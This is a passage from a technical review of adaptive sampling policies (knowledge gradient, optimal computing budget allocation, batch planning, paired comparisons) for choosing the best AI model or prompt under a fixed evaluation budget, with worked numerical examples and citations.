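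Wang and Powell ran a broader comparison on two problems, with a budget of five samples per alternative. One was a stock-ordering task with 100 alternatives, in which income depends on uncertain demand and unsold stock costs money. The other used a standard test function, with 169 grid points as the alternatives. The policies compared included equal allocation, always sampling the current leader, and two best-arm identification policies with proven finite-budget guarantees. In each of 1,000 runs, all the policies used the same pre-generated observations.

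No policy did best on both problems by every criterion. Wang and Powell, who had just proved a theoretical guarantee, concluded that such guarantees do not reliably indicate which policy will do best on a given kind of problem.

### The dispute over longer runs

*New greedy myopic and existing asymptotic sequential selection procedures* (Chick, Branke and Schmidt, 2007) reports a less favourable result. The allocation procedures that Chick and Inoue published in 2001 also aim to maximise the value of information, but they plan for a whole batch of samples and use approximations to make the calculation manageable. The 2007 procedures avoid most of those approximations, but they had to look one step ahead and sample a single alternative at a time. One of them is the knowledge gradient adapted to unknown variances.

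The new procedures did better when there were few alternatives and the total number of samples was small and fixed. They lost this advantage when there were more alternatives, when the required probability of correct selection was high, or when an adaptive stopping rule ended the sampling once the results looked good enough.

Frazier, Powell and Dayanik (2008) replied that the stopping rule was to blame. Branke, Chick and Schmidt (2005) describe this rule in *New Developments in Ranking and Selection*. It keeps sampling as long as the estimated expected opportunity cost exceeds a target. The estimate is the sum of the expected losses from choosing the leader over each rival.

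The reply is plausible, because such a sum can stay high for reasons that the knowledge gradient doesn't take into account. For models A, B and C the estimate is about 0.028. C accounts for 0.006 of it, because after 25 answers there is still a fair chance that C is the best. But the knowledge gradient doesn't select C, because one more answer from C has almost no expected value. An evaluator who combines the two may therefore keep sampling A and B partly because of C's share of the estimate. Later in 2008, Frazier and Powell designed a stopping rule to match the knowledge gradient, and it improved the results in several numerical tests.

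An evaluator with a fixed budget has no stopping rule, so for her the reply would remove one of the objections, but not those about many alternatives and high required certainty. Chick, Branke and Schmidt restated their finding in terms of the number of samples in a journal article, *Sequential sampling to myopically maximize the expected value of information* (2010). They found that once a procedure allocates more than a few dozen samples, the harm from looking only one step ahead typically outweighs the benefit of the more exact calculation.

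The two sets of simulations don't contradict each other outright. The 2008 problems had up to 1,000 samples in total, far more than a few dozen, but never more than ten per alternative, and they assumed a known variance, which the rival procedures have to estimate. The comparison also depends on what counts as one sample. In Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan's search for a good prompt, one measurement averages many examples, so the budget of 30 stays within the range where one-step rules were competitive in both sets of simulations. The help desk evaluator, who chooses a model afresh for each of 4,000 single answers, is far outside that range.

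## How does the rule spend a large budget, and do modified rules spend it better?

When an evaluator has thousands of answers to allocate, the share each model gets matters more than any single choice. Researchers study these shares by letting the budget grow, and they call a policy asymptotically optimal if it does well in the limit. The 2008 paper on the knowledge gradient uses the term for consistent policies. But *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (Yang, Gao and Ho, 2023) reserves it for rate-optimal policies, and shows that the knowledge gradient is not rate-optimal.

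Under most sensible policies, the chance of choosing the wrong model after n samples shrinks roughly like e^(−Γn). A policy with half the exponent Γ needs about twice the budget to reach the same small error. A consistent policy can have an exponent of zero. Expected improvement, another one-step rule, values a model by how far its true mean is expected to exceed the best of the other estimates. It is consistent, but in the limit it gives almost every sample to the leader. *A Review of Static and Dynamic Optimization for Ranking and Selection* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) points out that its error therefore shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so equal allocation eventually beats it.

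### The best fixed proportions

Peter Glynn and Sandeep Juneja worked out in 2004 which fixed division of the budget has the largest exponent. Suppose the evaluator already knew the true means and gave model i a share w_i of the n samples. Let model 1 be the best, and let δ_i be the distance from its true mean to that of rival i. The difference between their two averages then has mean δ_i and variance (σ₁²/w₁ + σ_i²/w_i)/n. The chance that the rival comes out ahead shrinks like e^(−G_i·n), where

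G_i = δ_i² / [2(σ₁²/w₁ + σ_i²/w_i)]

With enough samples, the rivals with the smallest G_i account for nearly all the wrong choices. The best shares therefore make the smallest G_i as large as possible, which leads to two balance conditions:

- G_i is the same for every rival. If it weren't, moving samples to the rival with the lowest value would raise the minimum.
- w₁²/σ₁² equals the sum of w_i²/σ_i² over all the rivals.

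The second condition sets the leader's share. If the leader receives a small extra share ε, the variance of every comparison falls by σ₁²ε/w₁². Rival i's share can then fall by ε(σ₁²/w₁²)(w_i²/σ_i²) without making its comparison with the leader less certain. At the optimum, these reductions add up to exactly ε, so shifting samples between the leader and its rivals gains nothing. The leader gets a large share because it takes part in every comparison. With equal variances and 19 rivals all equally far behind, it receives √19, or about 4.4, times as many samples as each rival.

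*Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures* cites a 2017 result that the same proportions also minimise expected opportunity cost in the limit. The size of a mistake doesn't affect the exponential rate because it only multiplies the probability of that mistake by a constant.

Optimal computing budget allocation approximates these proportions, though Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues derived it before Glynn and Juneja's analysis. They assumed that the leader receives far more samples than any rival, so the term σ₁²/w₁ drops out of G_i. The first balance condition then makes each rival's share proportional to σ_i²/δ_i², so a rival twice as far behind gets a quarter of the samples if its variance is the same. The leader's share follows from the second condition, which is unchanged.

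Both sets of proportions depend on the true means, which nobody knows in advance, so the evaluator first gives every model a few samples and calculates the proportions from the estimates. She gives the next sample to the model furthest below its target and recalculates after each score.

### The knowledge gradient's limiting proportions

The knowledge gradient has no target proportions, but after many samples its formula makes each model's sample count, n_x, proportional to σ_x/d_x. By then s_x, the standard deviation of the change that the next sample will make in a model's estimate, is close to σ_x/n_x. The value of a sample therefore depends mainly on d_x·n_x/σ_x, the number of these standard deviations between the model and a change of leader. The value falls steeply as this number grows, so the rule always samples a model for which the number is among the smallest, and this keeps the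 numbers nearly equal across models.

Ilya Ryzhov proved this result in 2016. With equal variances, each rival's share relative to the leader's is the runner-up's gap divided by that rival's own gap. The leader and the runner-up get the same share, since each is the other's closest competitor. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, the rule returned to C once A and B had 147 items each and C had 25. The ratio of 147 to 25 is 5.9, already close to the ratio of C's gap to the runner-up's, 0.12/0.02 = 6.

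This division gives too many samples to models far behind the leader, compared with the best proportions. A rival five times as far behind as the runner-up gets a fifth of the runner-up's samples, whereas optimal computing budget allocation would give it a twenty-fifth. The leader gets no extra samples even though it takes part in every comparison, and Peng and Chen conclude in their review that the knowledge gradient "shortchanges" it. Neither problem arises for two models with known variances, because both methods then divide the samples in proportion to the standard deviations. This agrees with the earlier result that the rule is optimal for two models with the same variance.

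*On the Finite-Time Performance of the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (2022) examines how soon these proportions appear. It proves that, from some point on, each of k models has received at least (t/k)^(3/4) of the first t samples. For 20 models and 4,000 answers, that is 53 answers each, but when the guarantee begins is unknown and can differ from run to run. The paper also gives upper and lower bounds on the ratio of each rival's samples to the leader's, which imply Ryzhov's limit. These bounds are very wide at ordinary budgets. With scores from 0 to 1 and a runner-up 0.02 behind, the lower bound on the runner-up's ratio stays below zero until about 8.3 million samples.

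### An example with twenty models

Suppose an evaluator compares 20 models whose scores all have the same variance. The runner-up is 0.02 behind the best model, and the other 18 are 0.10 behind. The knowledge gradient tends towards giving the leader and the runner-up equal shares of the budget and each distant model a fifth of that share. The leader therefore gets 1/(1 + 1 + 18 × 0.2), or about 18% of the budget, and the distant models together get 64%. The best proportions give the leader 42% and the distant models together less than 16%.

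The table compares four ways of dividing the budget. The error rates hold if the evaluator fixes each division in advance and the scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

| Division of the budget | Leader | Runner-up | Each distant model | Exponent (best = 1) | Wrong choices, 4,000 samples | 20,000 samples | 40,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
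| Equal allocation | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.12 | 36% | 16% | 8% |
| Knowledge gradient's limit | 17.9% | 17.9% | 3.6% | 0.42 | 27% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Optimal computing budget allocation | 37.1% | 36.6% | 1.5% | 0.87 | 59% | 0.5% | 0.007% |
| Best fixed proportions | 42.3% | 42.2% | 0.9% | 1 | 84% | 3.6% | 0.04% |

Judging by the exponent, the knowledge gradient needs about 2.4 times the budget of the best proportions, and equal allocation needs about 3.6 times the budget of the knowledge gradient. The gap between the knowledge gradient and the best proportions grows with the number of distant models. With 98 distant models instead of 18, the knowledge gradient would need 5.4 times the budget.

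The best proportions do less well when judged by error rate. At 4,000 samples, they leave only about 34 answers for each of the 18 distant models, so one or more of these models will often look better than the leader by luck. The exponent measures how fast the error in each comparison shrinks, but it doesn't account for the number of comparisons. Equalising G_i makes all 19 rivals about equally likely to be chosen by mistake, while under the knowledge gradient's proportions only the runner-up has much chance of this. At 20,000 samples, the knowledge gradient's proportions still produce slightly fewer mistakes, and the mistakes are much smaller because they nearly always consist of choosing the runner-up. The expected opportunity cost is 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.35 for the best proportions.

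Optimal computing budget allocation does surprisingly well here, even though its central assumption, that the leader should receive far more samples than the runner-up, is false. The two should receive about the same number. The approximation reduces the exponent by only 13%, and the extra samples it gives to distant models help at practical budgets. The best proportions do better only above 100,000 samples, where the chance of a wrong choice is below one in a billion.

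Peng and Chen's review reports the same effect in simulations. With ten alternatives whose means were one unit apart and a standard deviation of six, the best long-run proportions, calculated from the true means, did worse than equal allocation until the budget reached about 400 samples. A sequential version that had to estimate the means did best at every budget tested, up to 500. It gave each alternative ten samples at the start and then recalculated its target proportions after every sample. Adapting to the scores helped more than knowing those proportions, presumably because a sequential policy can take more samples from an alternative that looks good by luck, which corrects the estimate.

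### One-step rules that reach the best proportions

Several policies that look only one step ahead still approach the best proportions, so one-step lookahead does not by itself cause the knowledge gradient's poor proportions. These policies differ from the knowledge gradient in how they measure the benefit of a sample.

The improved knowledge gradient, which Yang and colleagues propose, tries to raise the probability of correct selection instead of the highest posterior mean. That probability has no simple formula for three or more models, so the policy adds up a separate term for each rival:

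sum over rivals x of exp(−d_x² / [2(v_x + v₁)])

Here d_x is the estimated gap to the current leader, and v_x and v₁ are the posterior variances of the rival and the leader. Each term is a rough estimate, somewhat too high, of the chance that the rival is truly better. The policy assumes the current leader will stay the same and samples the model whose next score should reduce the sum the most. According to a theorem by Yang and colleagues, each model's share of the samples approaches the best proportion, and no policy makes the posterior probability of a wrong choice shrink at a faster exponential rate. The same approach extends to threshold problems, such as finding every model within a given distance of the best.

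The tests of the improved rule covered seven problems, each at two budgets. Three problems were synthetic, and the others used data from a drug trial, drug reviews and cartoon caption contests. The improved rule made the fewest wrong choices in all 14 comparisons, and the original knowledge gradient rule beat equal allocation in 11. On one problem with ten alternatives and 5,000 samples, the improved rule chose wrongly in 3% of runs, compared with 14% for the original rule and 22% for equal allocation.

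The results are convincing because they consistently favor the improved rule, although each figure comes from only 100 runs, too few to distinguish 4% from 5%. The comparison also counts only wrong choices, which the improved rule, unlike the original, is designed to reduce. In the drug-review problem, even with 98,000 samples, the improved rule chose wrongly in 23% of runs and the original in 28%. But the two best alternatives had mean ratings of 5.877 and 5.868, so the runner-up was worse by less than a hundredth of a rating point.

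Peng and colleagues, who treat selection as stochastic control, use a policy based on the least certain comparison. For each rival, it calculates d_x²/(v_x + v₁), the squared gap divided by the variance of the difference, and it samples the model whose next score would most raise the smallest ratio. The lookahead sets the next score equal to the model's current estimate, so only the variance changes and the calculation is even simpler than the knowledge gradient's. Peng and colleagues call the policy optimal both one step ahead and asymptotically. The one-step claim refers to this approximate objective, and the asymptotic claim means that the sampling proportions converge to the best ones.

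In the example with A, B and C, the ratio is 0.066 for B and 1.42 for C. A sample of B would raise the smaller ratio to 0.0667 and a sample of A would raise it to 0.0661, so the policy tests B, as the knowledge gradient does. If the averages stayed where they are, the knowledge gradient would return to C once A and B had 147 items each. This policy would not return to C until they had about 1,775 each, when B would be no more likely than C to be truly better than A. Until then, it would rely on only 25 answers from C. That is efficient in the long run, but a good model with an unlucky start could go untested for a long time.

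Some older rules have the same long-run property. *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures* analyses three that researchers had used for years without knowing their limiting behaviour. Two apply one-step lookahead to an approximate probability of correct selection, and the third applies it to an approximate expected opportunity cost. All three use variances estimated from the samples and converge to the best proportions.

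Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement over the knowledge gradient to a reward that depends only on whether the chosen model is the best one, rather than on its value. But a one-step rule based on opportunity cost can also reach the best proportions, so the change of reward can't be the whole explanation. Under all the rules that reach them, a sample has value if it makes a comparison with the current leader more certain. The knowledge gradient counts only the chance that the sample will change which model leads.

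Extra samples can make individual comparisons more certain and still lower the probability of selecting the best alternative. Peng and Chen's review simulated three alternatives with means of 0.001, 0 and 0, where the best was also the noisiest. As the budget rose from 30 to 45 samples, the probability of correct selection fell under all seven adaptive policies tested, including the knowledge gradient. When the means are nearly tied, a noisy average is more likely than a precise one to be the highest, so extra samples of the best alternative can remove its advantage. This drop would matter little to an evaluator concerned with opportunity cost, since the mean of a wrong selection is only 0.001 below the best.

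### Can any policy achieve the best rate?

The theorem for the improved knowledge gradient is about the posterior probability of a wrong choice, which describes the evaluator's remaining doubt in a single run. This probability need not shrink at the same rate as the frequentist error rate, which is the share of all possible runs that end in a wrong choice.

Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*, found this mistake in a published proof about exploration sampling, a policy for assigning treatments in experiments. Suppose the doubt shrinks exponentially except in a fraction 1/√n of runs, where early bad luck keeps it at one half. That fraction goes to zero, so the doubt converges in probability at the exponential rate. But the average error is still about 1/(2√n), or 0.5% after 10,000 samples. Even if the doubt converged at the exponential rate in every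 run, the average error might not, because convergence may begin very late in some runs. Proofs that a policy's sampling proportions converge also don't establish how fast the average error shrinks.

The gap can't always be closed. The best fixed proportions depend on the true means, and a policy that has to learn those means may need more samples. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) showed that with K alternatives, the number of samples can grow by a factor of log(K). Ariu and colleagues used that paper's construction to prove that, for every policy, there is a problem on which its exponent is at most C/log(K) times that of the best fixed proportions, for some constant C. They don't specify C, so we can conclude little about 20 models, but the result rules out a policy that achieves the best fixed rate on every problem with any number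 of alternatives.

Qin (2022) asked in *Open Problem* whether fixed-budget selection has a universal benchmark, a best possible rate that one policy could reach on every problem. Fixed-confidence selection has one. Fixed-budget selection also has one for two normal alternatives with known variances, and a fixed split in proportion to the standard deviations reaches it. Degenne (2023) proved in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* that, for a broad class of selection problems, any such benchmark must equal the rate of the best fixed proportions. Degenne then showed that no single policy reaches that rate on every problem when there are enough alternatives, or even when there are only two and their scores are right or wrong.

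Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023) proved in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* that, for two alternatives with right-or-wrong scores, no policy can match equal allocation's exponent on every problem and beat it on at least one. To do as well as equal allocation everywhere, a policy must split its samples evenly when the two means are nearly equal, because an uneven split there would make it do worse than equal allocation on some other problem. They then showed that any policy with this property has an exponent no better than equal allocation's.

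Accepting this loses little in a head-to-head comparison. If two models answer 95% and 80% of items correctly, the best split gives about 45% of the samples to the stronger model, but its exponent is only about 1% higher than that of an equal split. With more than two alternatives, adaptive policies can gain much more, as the 20-model example shows, but a policy that gains on some problems may not gain on all of them. The same paper shows that equal allocation beats Successive Rejects, a well-known policy that drops the worst alternative after each of several rounds, on some problems.

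All these results assume a fixed number of alternatives and a growing budget. In *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection*, Li, Fan and Hong (2023) let the number of alternatives k grow and asked how large a budget keeps the probability of correct selection above zero. Optimal computing budget allocation needs a budget that grows like k·log(k), while a greedy rule that always samples the current leader needs one that grows only in proportion to k, provided the best alternative stays a fixed distance ahead.

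In one simulation, the best alternative was 0.1 ahead of all the others, the standard deviation was 0.5 and the budget was 100 samples per alternative. As the number of alternatives, k, rose from 4 to 4,096, the probability of correct selection fell towards zero under optimal computing budget allocation but levelled off at about 25% under the greedy rule. The greedy rule isn't consistent, because it may never return to the best alternative after a bad first score. Giving every alternative more samples at the start reduces that risk, and the rule becomes consistent as the number of starting samples grows. The extra factor of log(k) matters little for 20 models, but it could matter in a search through thousands of prompts.

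## What happens when one more answer cannot change the leader?

Most benchmark items are scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the normal distribution behind the knowledge gradient's formula is only an approximation. With an exact treatment of right-or-wrong scores, the expected benefit of one more answer is often zero for every AI model, and the rule then has no basis for choosing which one to test.

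### The rule for right-or-wrong scores

The exact model is called Beta-Bernoulli. Each answer is a Bernoulli sample, which is 1 (right) with probability θ and 0 (wrong) otherwise, where θ is the AI model's true mean score. The evaluator describes her beliefs about θ with a Beta distribution over the values from 0 to 1, which has parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b). A right answer adds one to a, and a wrong answer adds one to b. If she starts with a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, meaning she considers every value of θ equally plausible. After r right answers out of n, her posterior mean is then (r + 1)/(n + 2), the fraction she would have observed with one extra right answer and one extra wrong one.

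With a uniform prior, the earlier example of models A, B and C gives the following values.

| Model | Right answers | Posterior mean | After one more right answer | After one more wrong answer | Shortest run that changes the leader | Chance of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 100 | 0.7157 | 0.7184 | 0.7087 | 4 wrong | 0.75% |
| B | 35 of 50 | 0.6923 | 0.6981 | 0.6792 | 5 right | 17% |
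| C | 15 of 25 | 0.5926 | 0.6071 | 0.5714 | 12 right | 0.64% |

No single answer changes the leader. If the evaluator tests B or C, the highest posterior mean stays at A's 0.7157 whatever the result. If she tests A, that figure rises to 0.7184 with probability 0.7157 and falls to 0.7087 with probability 0.2843, so its expected value is still exactly 0.7157. The knowledge gradient is therefore zero for all three models.

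When one more answer cannot change the leader, the knowledge gradient is zero for every model, however many answers are left in the budget. Zero is the right value with one, two or three answers left, because no results could change the evaluator's choice, and she could save the money. But with four left, one wrong answer from A and three right ones from B would put B narrowly ahead, and with thousands left, the leader could easily change.

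### When the one-step value is zero

Let N be a + b, the number of answers including the two from the prior, and let m be the posterior mean. A right answer raises the mean by (1 − m)/(N + 1), and a wrong one lowers it by m/(N + 1). Testing a model that is behind has a positive one-step value only if a right answer would lift it past the leader, and testing the leader has one only if a wrong answer would drop it below the runner-up. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) proves a general version of this condition for scores with a minimum and a maximum. The paper studies bandits in which every payout counts, but the condition concerns the same one-step value.

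The condition for a positive value is hard to meet after equal allocation. If every model has answered the same number of items, a lead of one right answer makes the value zero for all of them. Suppose the help desk evaluator gets 100 answers from each of her eight candidates before she starts to adapt. Unless two candidates tie for first place, the value of the 801st answer is zero whichever candidate gives it, so the rule can't determine which one to test next.

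Even when testing some model has positive one-step value, the rule can make a strange choice. Edwards and colleagues construct a case that, for right-or-wrong scores, amounts to comparing a model with one right answer out of three to another with one out of four, counting the prior. A wrong answer from the first model would lower its mean to 0.25, the same as the second's, so testing it has no one-step value. A right answer from the second would raise its mean to 0.40, above the first model's 0.33. The rule therefore tests the second model, although it has the lower mean and the evaluator already knows more about it. The proof that the rule is optimal for two models relies on the rule testing the less-known model, so it doesn't carry over to right-or-wrong scores.

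Under the normal model, the value of one more answer is never exactly zero, because a normal score has no upper or lower limit. The earlier ranking of B, then A, then C therefore depended on scores that no item can produce. The order is still reasonable, because it reflects how extreme the next score would have to be to change the leader, which depends on each model's gap and how much testing it has had. But the sizes of the values mean very little, since they come from the far tail of a bell curve that the scores don't follow.

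### What the rule does when every value is zero

A program still has to choose a model to test, and many programs break ties by taking the first entry in the list. Suppose A comes first and its true mean is 0.72. The program then keeps testing A, whose posterior mean will probably settle near 0.72 without coming close to B's 0.692 again. In that case the program never tests B again, even if B's true mean is 0.80.

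So the exact rule isn't consistent if it breaks ties this way. The consistency proof for normal scores relied on a neglected model's knowledge gradient staying above some positive number, but here the gradient can stay at zero.

*Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2014) proves that a similar failure occurs in a related problem. A company pays online workers to label items as positive or negative, and it wants to learn the majority view on as many items as possible. It therefore compares each item with a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of with the other items. The budget is a number of labels, and the policy chooses which item gets the next one.

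Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with three items. The first has two positive labels, the second has one positive and one negative, and the third has one positive. With a uniform prior, the chance that the third item is truly positive is 3/4. Another positive label, which has probability 2/3, would raise this to 7/8, and a negative one would lower it to 1/2. Weighted by probability, these two outcomes average 3/4, so the expected gain from one more label is zero, even though the item has only one label so far. The expected gain is also zero for the first item, but 3/16 for the second.

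The one-step value of another label is zero for every item whose positive and negative counts, including the prior, are unequal. Starting from a uniform prior, the knowledge gradient collects one label for each item, after which no item has equal counts and every one-step value is zero. If the rule breaks ties by list order, it then collects every further label for the first item, however large the budget.

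Breaking ties at random avoids this, since every item keeps getting labels. But most of the labels then go to items chosen at random. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, this version did only slightly better than uniform sampling. A model evaluator should expect a similarly small gain from her adaptive system, because ties at zero are common in her problem too.

### Why the first few answers can be worthless

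The value of more answers from B follows an S-curve, as in the earlier example of a new model ten points behind its rival, but this curve starts completely flat because the first four answers can't overturn A's lead. Thirteen answers raise the expected score of the chosen model by 0.30 percentage points, and twenty raise it by 0.45. Knowing B's true mean exactly would raise it by about 1.5 points, so no number of answers from B could add more than that.

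Economists have known since a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz that information need not have diminishing returns. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, points out that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures information. One natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while another, which he calls adversarial, almost never does. An evaluator has little choice of measure, because she pays for each answer and so has to measure information in answers.

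There is also no general rule for when returns diminish. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, write that plausible general claims about the value of information are false, so researchers have to restrict the kinds of decisions they study.

*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) models people who can buy information before making a choice and who know that more will arrive later for free. A small purchase that would be worthless by itself then has value, because it might change their choice when combined with the later information. An evaluator with 4,000 answers left is in a similar position. One right answer from B is useful if four more follow it, but the knowledge gradient is calculated as if no more answers will follow.

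*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Peter Frazier and Warren Powell, 2010) shows that in ranking and selection, returns from further sampling diminish once each alternative has enough samples. Before that point, an evaluator with many identical alternatives often does better to ignore some of them completely than to spread the budget over all of them.

For example, suppose an evaluator can allocate 100 answers among 100 prompts. Her prior for each prompt has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.45. Testing every prompt once should raise the expected score of her final choice by 5.4 percentage points. Testing only ten prompts, ten times each, should raise it by 8.8 points.

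### Looking ahead over a block

A direct remedy is to value several answers at once. In *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, Powell describes KG(*), a variant that he and Frazier proposed to deal with the S-curve by maximising the average value per sample. For each model, the evaluator calculates the value of a block of one answer, two answers and so on up to the remaining budget, and divides each value by the number of answers in the block. She then tests the model with the highest average for any block. She can recalculate after each answer.

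With right-or-wrong scores, the value of a block is a sum over the possible numbers of right answers. A block of five answers from B would change the leader only if all five were right. That has a 17% chance of happening and would put B ahead by 0.0036, so the block is worth 0.00062, or 0.00012 per answer. The best block length for B is 13 answers, worth 0.00023 per answer. The best blocks for the other two models are longer: about 40 answers for A, worth about 0.00006 per answer, and about 50 for C, worth about 0.00002 per answer.

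With blocks, the order is still B, A, C, as it was under one-step lookahead with normal scores, but the differences are far smaller. An answer from B is now worth about four times as much as one from A, down from about 10,000 times. Testing C is also no longer pointless, because a long enough run of answers can show whether its poor start was bad luck.

Trying every block length at every step requires only modest extra computation. With eight models and 4,000 answers, the evaluator computes about 64 million block values instead of 32,000, but each is a single formula under the normal model. The evaluator could also try only a few lengths to save time.

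A more serious limitation is that each block belongs to a single model, so the calculation misses combinations that would also change the leader, such as one wrong answer from A and three right answers from B. Powell, a developer of KG(*), reports good results for it when the S-curve is pronounced. He is judging his own method, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

### The optimistic knowledge gradient

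Chen and colleagues use a different remedy for their labelling problem, the optimistic knowledge gradient, which replaces the expected gain with the gain from the better of the two possible labels. For their three items, the better label raises the chance of a correct final label by 1/16, 3/16 and 1/8. The optimistic rule therefore ranks the second item highest, then the third, then the first, whereas the original rule gave the first and third the same score.

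The optimistic gain is always positive, and it shrinks towards zero as an item receives more labels. A neglected item's gain therefore eventually exceeds all the others, so the number of labels for every item grows without limit. Chen and colleagues prove that the rule is consistent, but they give no guarantee for a finite budget.

In simulations with 50 items and 2 to 20 labels per item, the optimistic rule beat uniform sampling, the randomised knowledge gradient and two other methods in most settings. On 800 real sentence pairs, a version that also estimated each worker's reliability reached 92% accuracy with 40% of the available labels. Without those reliability estimates, a policy based on Gittins indices did slightly better on the same data, but took about 24 times as long to compute at the smallest budget.

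*Bayes-Optimal Effort Allocation in Crowdsourcing* (2015) reports that another index policy consistently did better than the rule in crowd-labelling simulations, especially with few items, and came within 0.03% of the best possible result in one simulation.

The idea doesn't carry over easily to model comparison. If the evaluator measures gain by the highest posterior mean, a right answer from A raises it by 0.0028, while one from B or C doesn't raise it. The optimistic rule then tests A, as the greedy policy would, and can pass over a good model forever.

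It works better if she measures gain by the probability that the leader is the best, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues use. A now has about a 61% chance of being truly better than B. A wrong answer from B would raise that to about 68%, and a right answer from A would raise it to only about 63%, so the optimistic rule would have her test B next. But the consistency proof covers items that are each compared with a fixed threshold, not models compared with one another. This version also targets the probability of correct selection instead of expected opportunity cost.

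The choice of prior also matters. When most items in the simulations were strongly positive, the optimistic rule with a uniform prior needed at least 16 labels per item to match the same rule with the correct prior. A uniform prior causes a similar problem for strong models on an easy benchmark, because it pulls their early estimates towards 0.5, especially for the models with the fewest answers. In the example with A, B and C, the uniform prior widens the gap between A and B from 0.020 to 0.023.

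### Planning over the whole remaining budget

The most thorough of these remedies considers every remaining answer. Che and Namkoong (2023) call their version Residual Horizon Optimization in *Adaptive Experimentation at Scale*. They designed it for experiments in which results arrive in a few large batches.

Before each batch, the evaluator finds the best fixed division of all the remaining answers, as if she could not revise it later. She uses those proportions for the next batch only. When the results arrive, she updates her posteriors and plans again for the remaining answers.

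The calculation relies on averages. A single score is 0 or 1, but the average of a batch is close to normally distributed, so the normal model now describes something that can really happen. If model x has an effective sample size of n_x and receives r_x more answers, the standard deviation of the coming change in its posterior mean is

σ√(r_x / (n_x(n_x + r_x)))

With r_x = 1, this is s_x from the one-step formula. The evaluator looks for the division that maximizes the expected value of the highest final mean. Che and Namkoong search for it using stochastic gradient descent, the method commonly used to train neural networks, which improves the division in small steps based on simulated results.

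Unlike the knowledge gradient, this plan depends on how much of the budget is left. In the normal version of the example, with 100 answers left, the best fixed division gives 75 to B, 25 to A and none to C. With 1,000 left, C should get roughly 200, because a long investigation of C is worthwhile only when the budget is large.

The plan is limited too, because it doesn't account for the chance to adapt after later batches. Che and Namkoong show that, under their normal approximation of the experiment, the plan is the best of the policies that don't account for future feedback and always does better than equal allocation.

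The method did best among the batch policies compared on 493 (77%) of 640 simulated problems, which varied in the number of alternatives, the number of batches, the noise and the priors. On the problems with 100 alternatives, right-or-wrong scores and Beta priors, it kept its advantage even when a batch averaged only one sample per alternative, and even against policies that were given the exact distribution of the scores. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the other remedies, but in all these simulations the method was given the correct prior for the means, which a model evaluator would have to guess.

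The method also needs a variance for each model, but in Che and Namkoong's tests a rough estimate from a small first batch was enough. They add that adaptation of any kind helps only when the gaps between the alternatives are about as large as the noise in a batch average. If the gaps are much larger, the first batch is enough to identify the best alternative. If they are much smaller, no policy can do noticeably better than equal allocation.

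Batches also save time. The knowledge gradient needs each score before it can choose the next model, so 4,000 answers take 4,000 rounds of waiting. If an answer and its grading take 30 seconds, that is about 33 hours. An evaluator who sends out 400 items at a time needs only ten rounds. *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) focuses on experiments with at most ten batches and lets the experimenter choose other goals, such as finding the best few alternatives instead of a single winner.

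## Are the samples in a model evaluation independent?

The formulas behind every rule so far, including the plans for whole batches, assume independent samples. When different models answer the same items, their scores depend on one another because an item that is easy for one model is usually easy for the others. This dependence can make a comparison more precise. Scores from a single model also depend on one another when its items come in groups, when it answers the same item several times, or when one automatic judge grades every answer, which usually makes a comparison less precise.

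### Two models on the same items

Zouhar and colleagues describe a score as a sum of three parts:

score of model m on item x = q_m + d_x + ε

Here q_m is the model's quality, d_x is how much easier or harder item x is than the average item, and ε is independent noise. Let v be the variance of a single score and r the share of v that comes from item difficulty. Then r is also the correlation between two models' scores on the same item.

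When models A and B answer the same n items, d_x raises or lowers both scores by the same amount and cancels in the difference. Only the two noise terms remain, each with variance v(1 − r), so the variance of the difference between the two averages is

2v(1 − r)/n

When two models answer the same n items, the variance of the difference between their mean scores is 2v(1 − r)/n, where v is the variance of each model's item scores and r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same item. With different items for each model, the variance would be 2v/n, so pairing has the same effect as multiplying the number of items by 1/(1 − r). Simulation researchers get this benefit by using common random numbers to test all the alternatives under the same random conditions.

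The additive model is only an approximation for right-or-wrong scores, but the evaluator can calculate the variance of the difference between two models' scores from the items on which they disagree. If only A is right on a fraction a of the items and only B on a fraction b, the variance of the difference on one item is a + b − (a − b)². Suppose A answers 72% correctly and B 70%, and they disagree on 20% of the items. Then a = 0.11, b = 0.09 and the variance is 0.20. If their scores were independent, they would disagree on 41% of the items and the variance would be 0.41. The correlation between their scores is therefore about 0.5.

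### How similar current models are

Two models' scores on the same question typically have a correlation of about 0.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of question-level scores. The variance of the difference between two models' scores was close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single score for a model with accuracy p. If each model's scores have variance v and the correlation between them is r, the difference has variance 2v(1 − r), and setting this equal to v gives r = 0.5. Wang suspects that the pattern is so regular because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods.

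HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 programming problems. When models solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 12 percentage points to reach significance at the 5% level. A paired comparison needs 8 points, and a paired comparison that also averages many answers per problem needs only 2 to 4.

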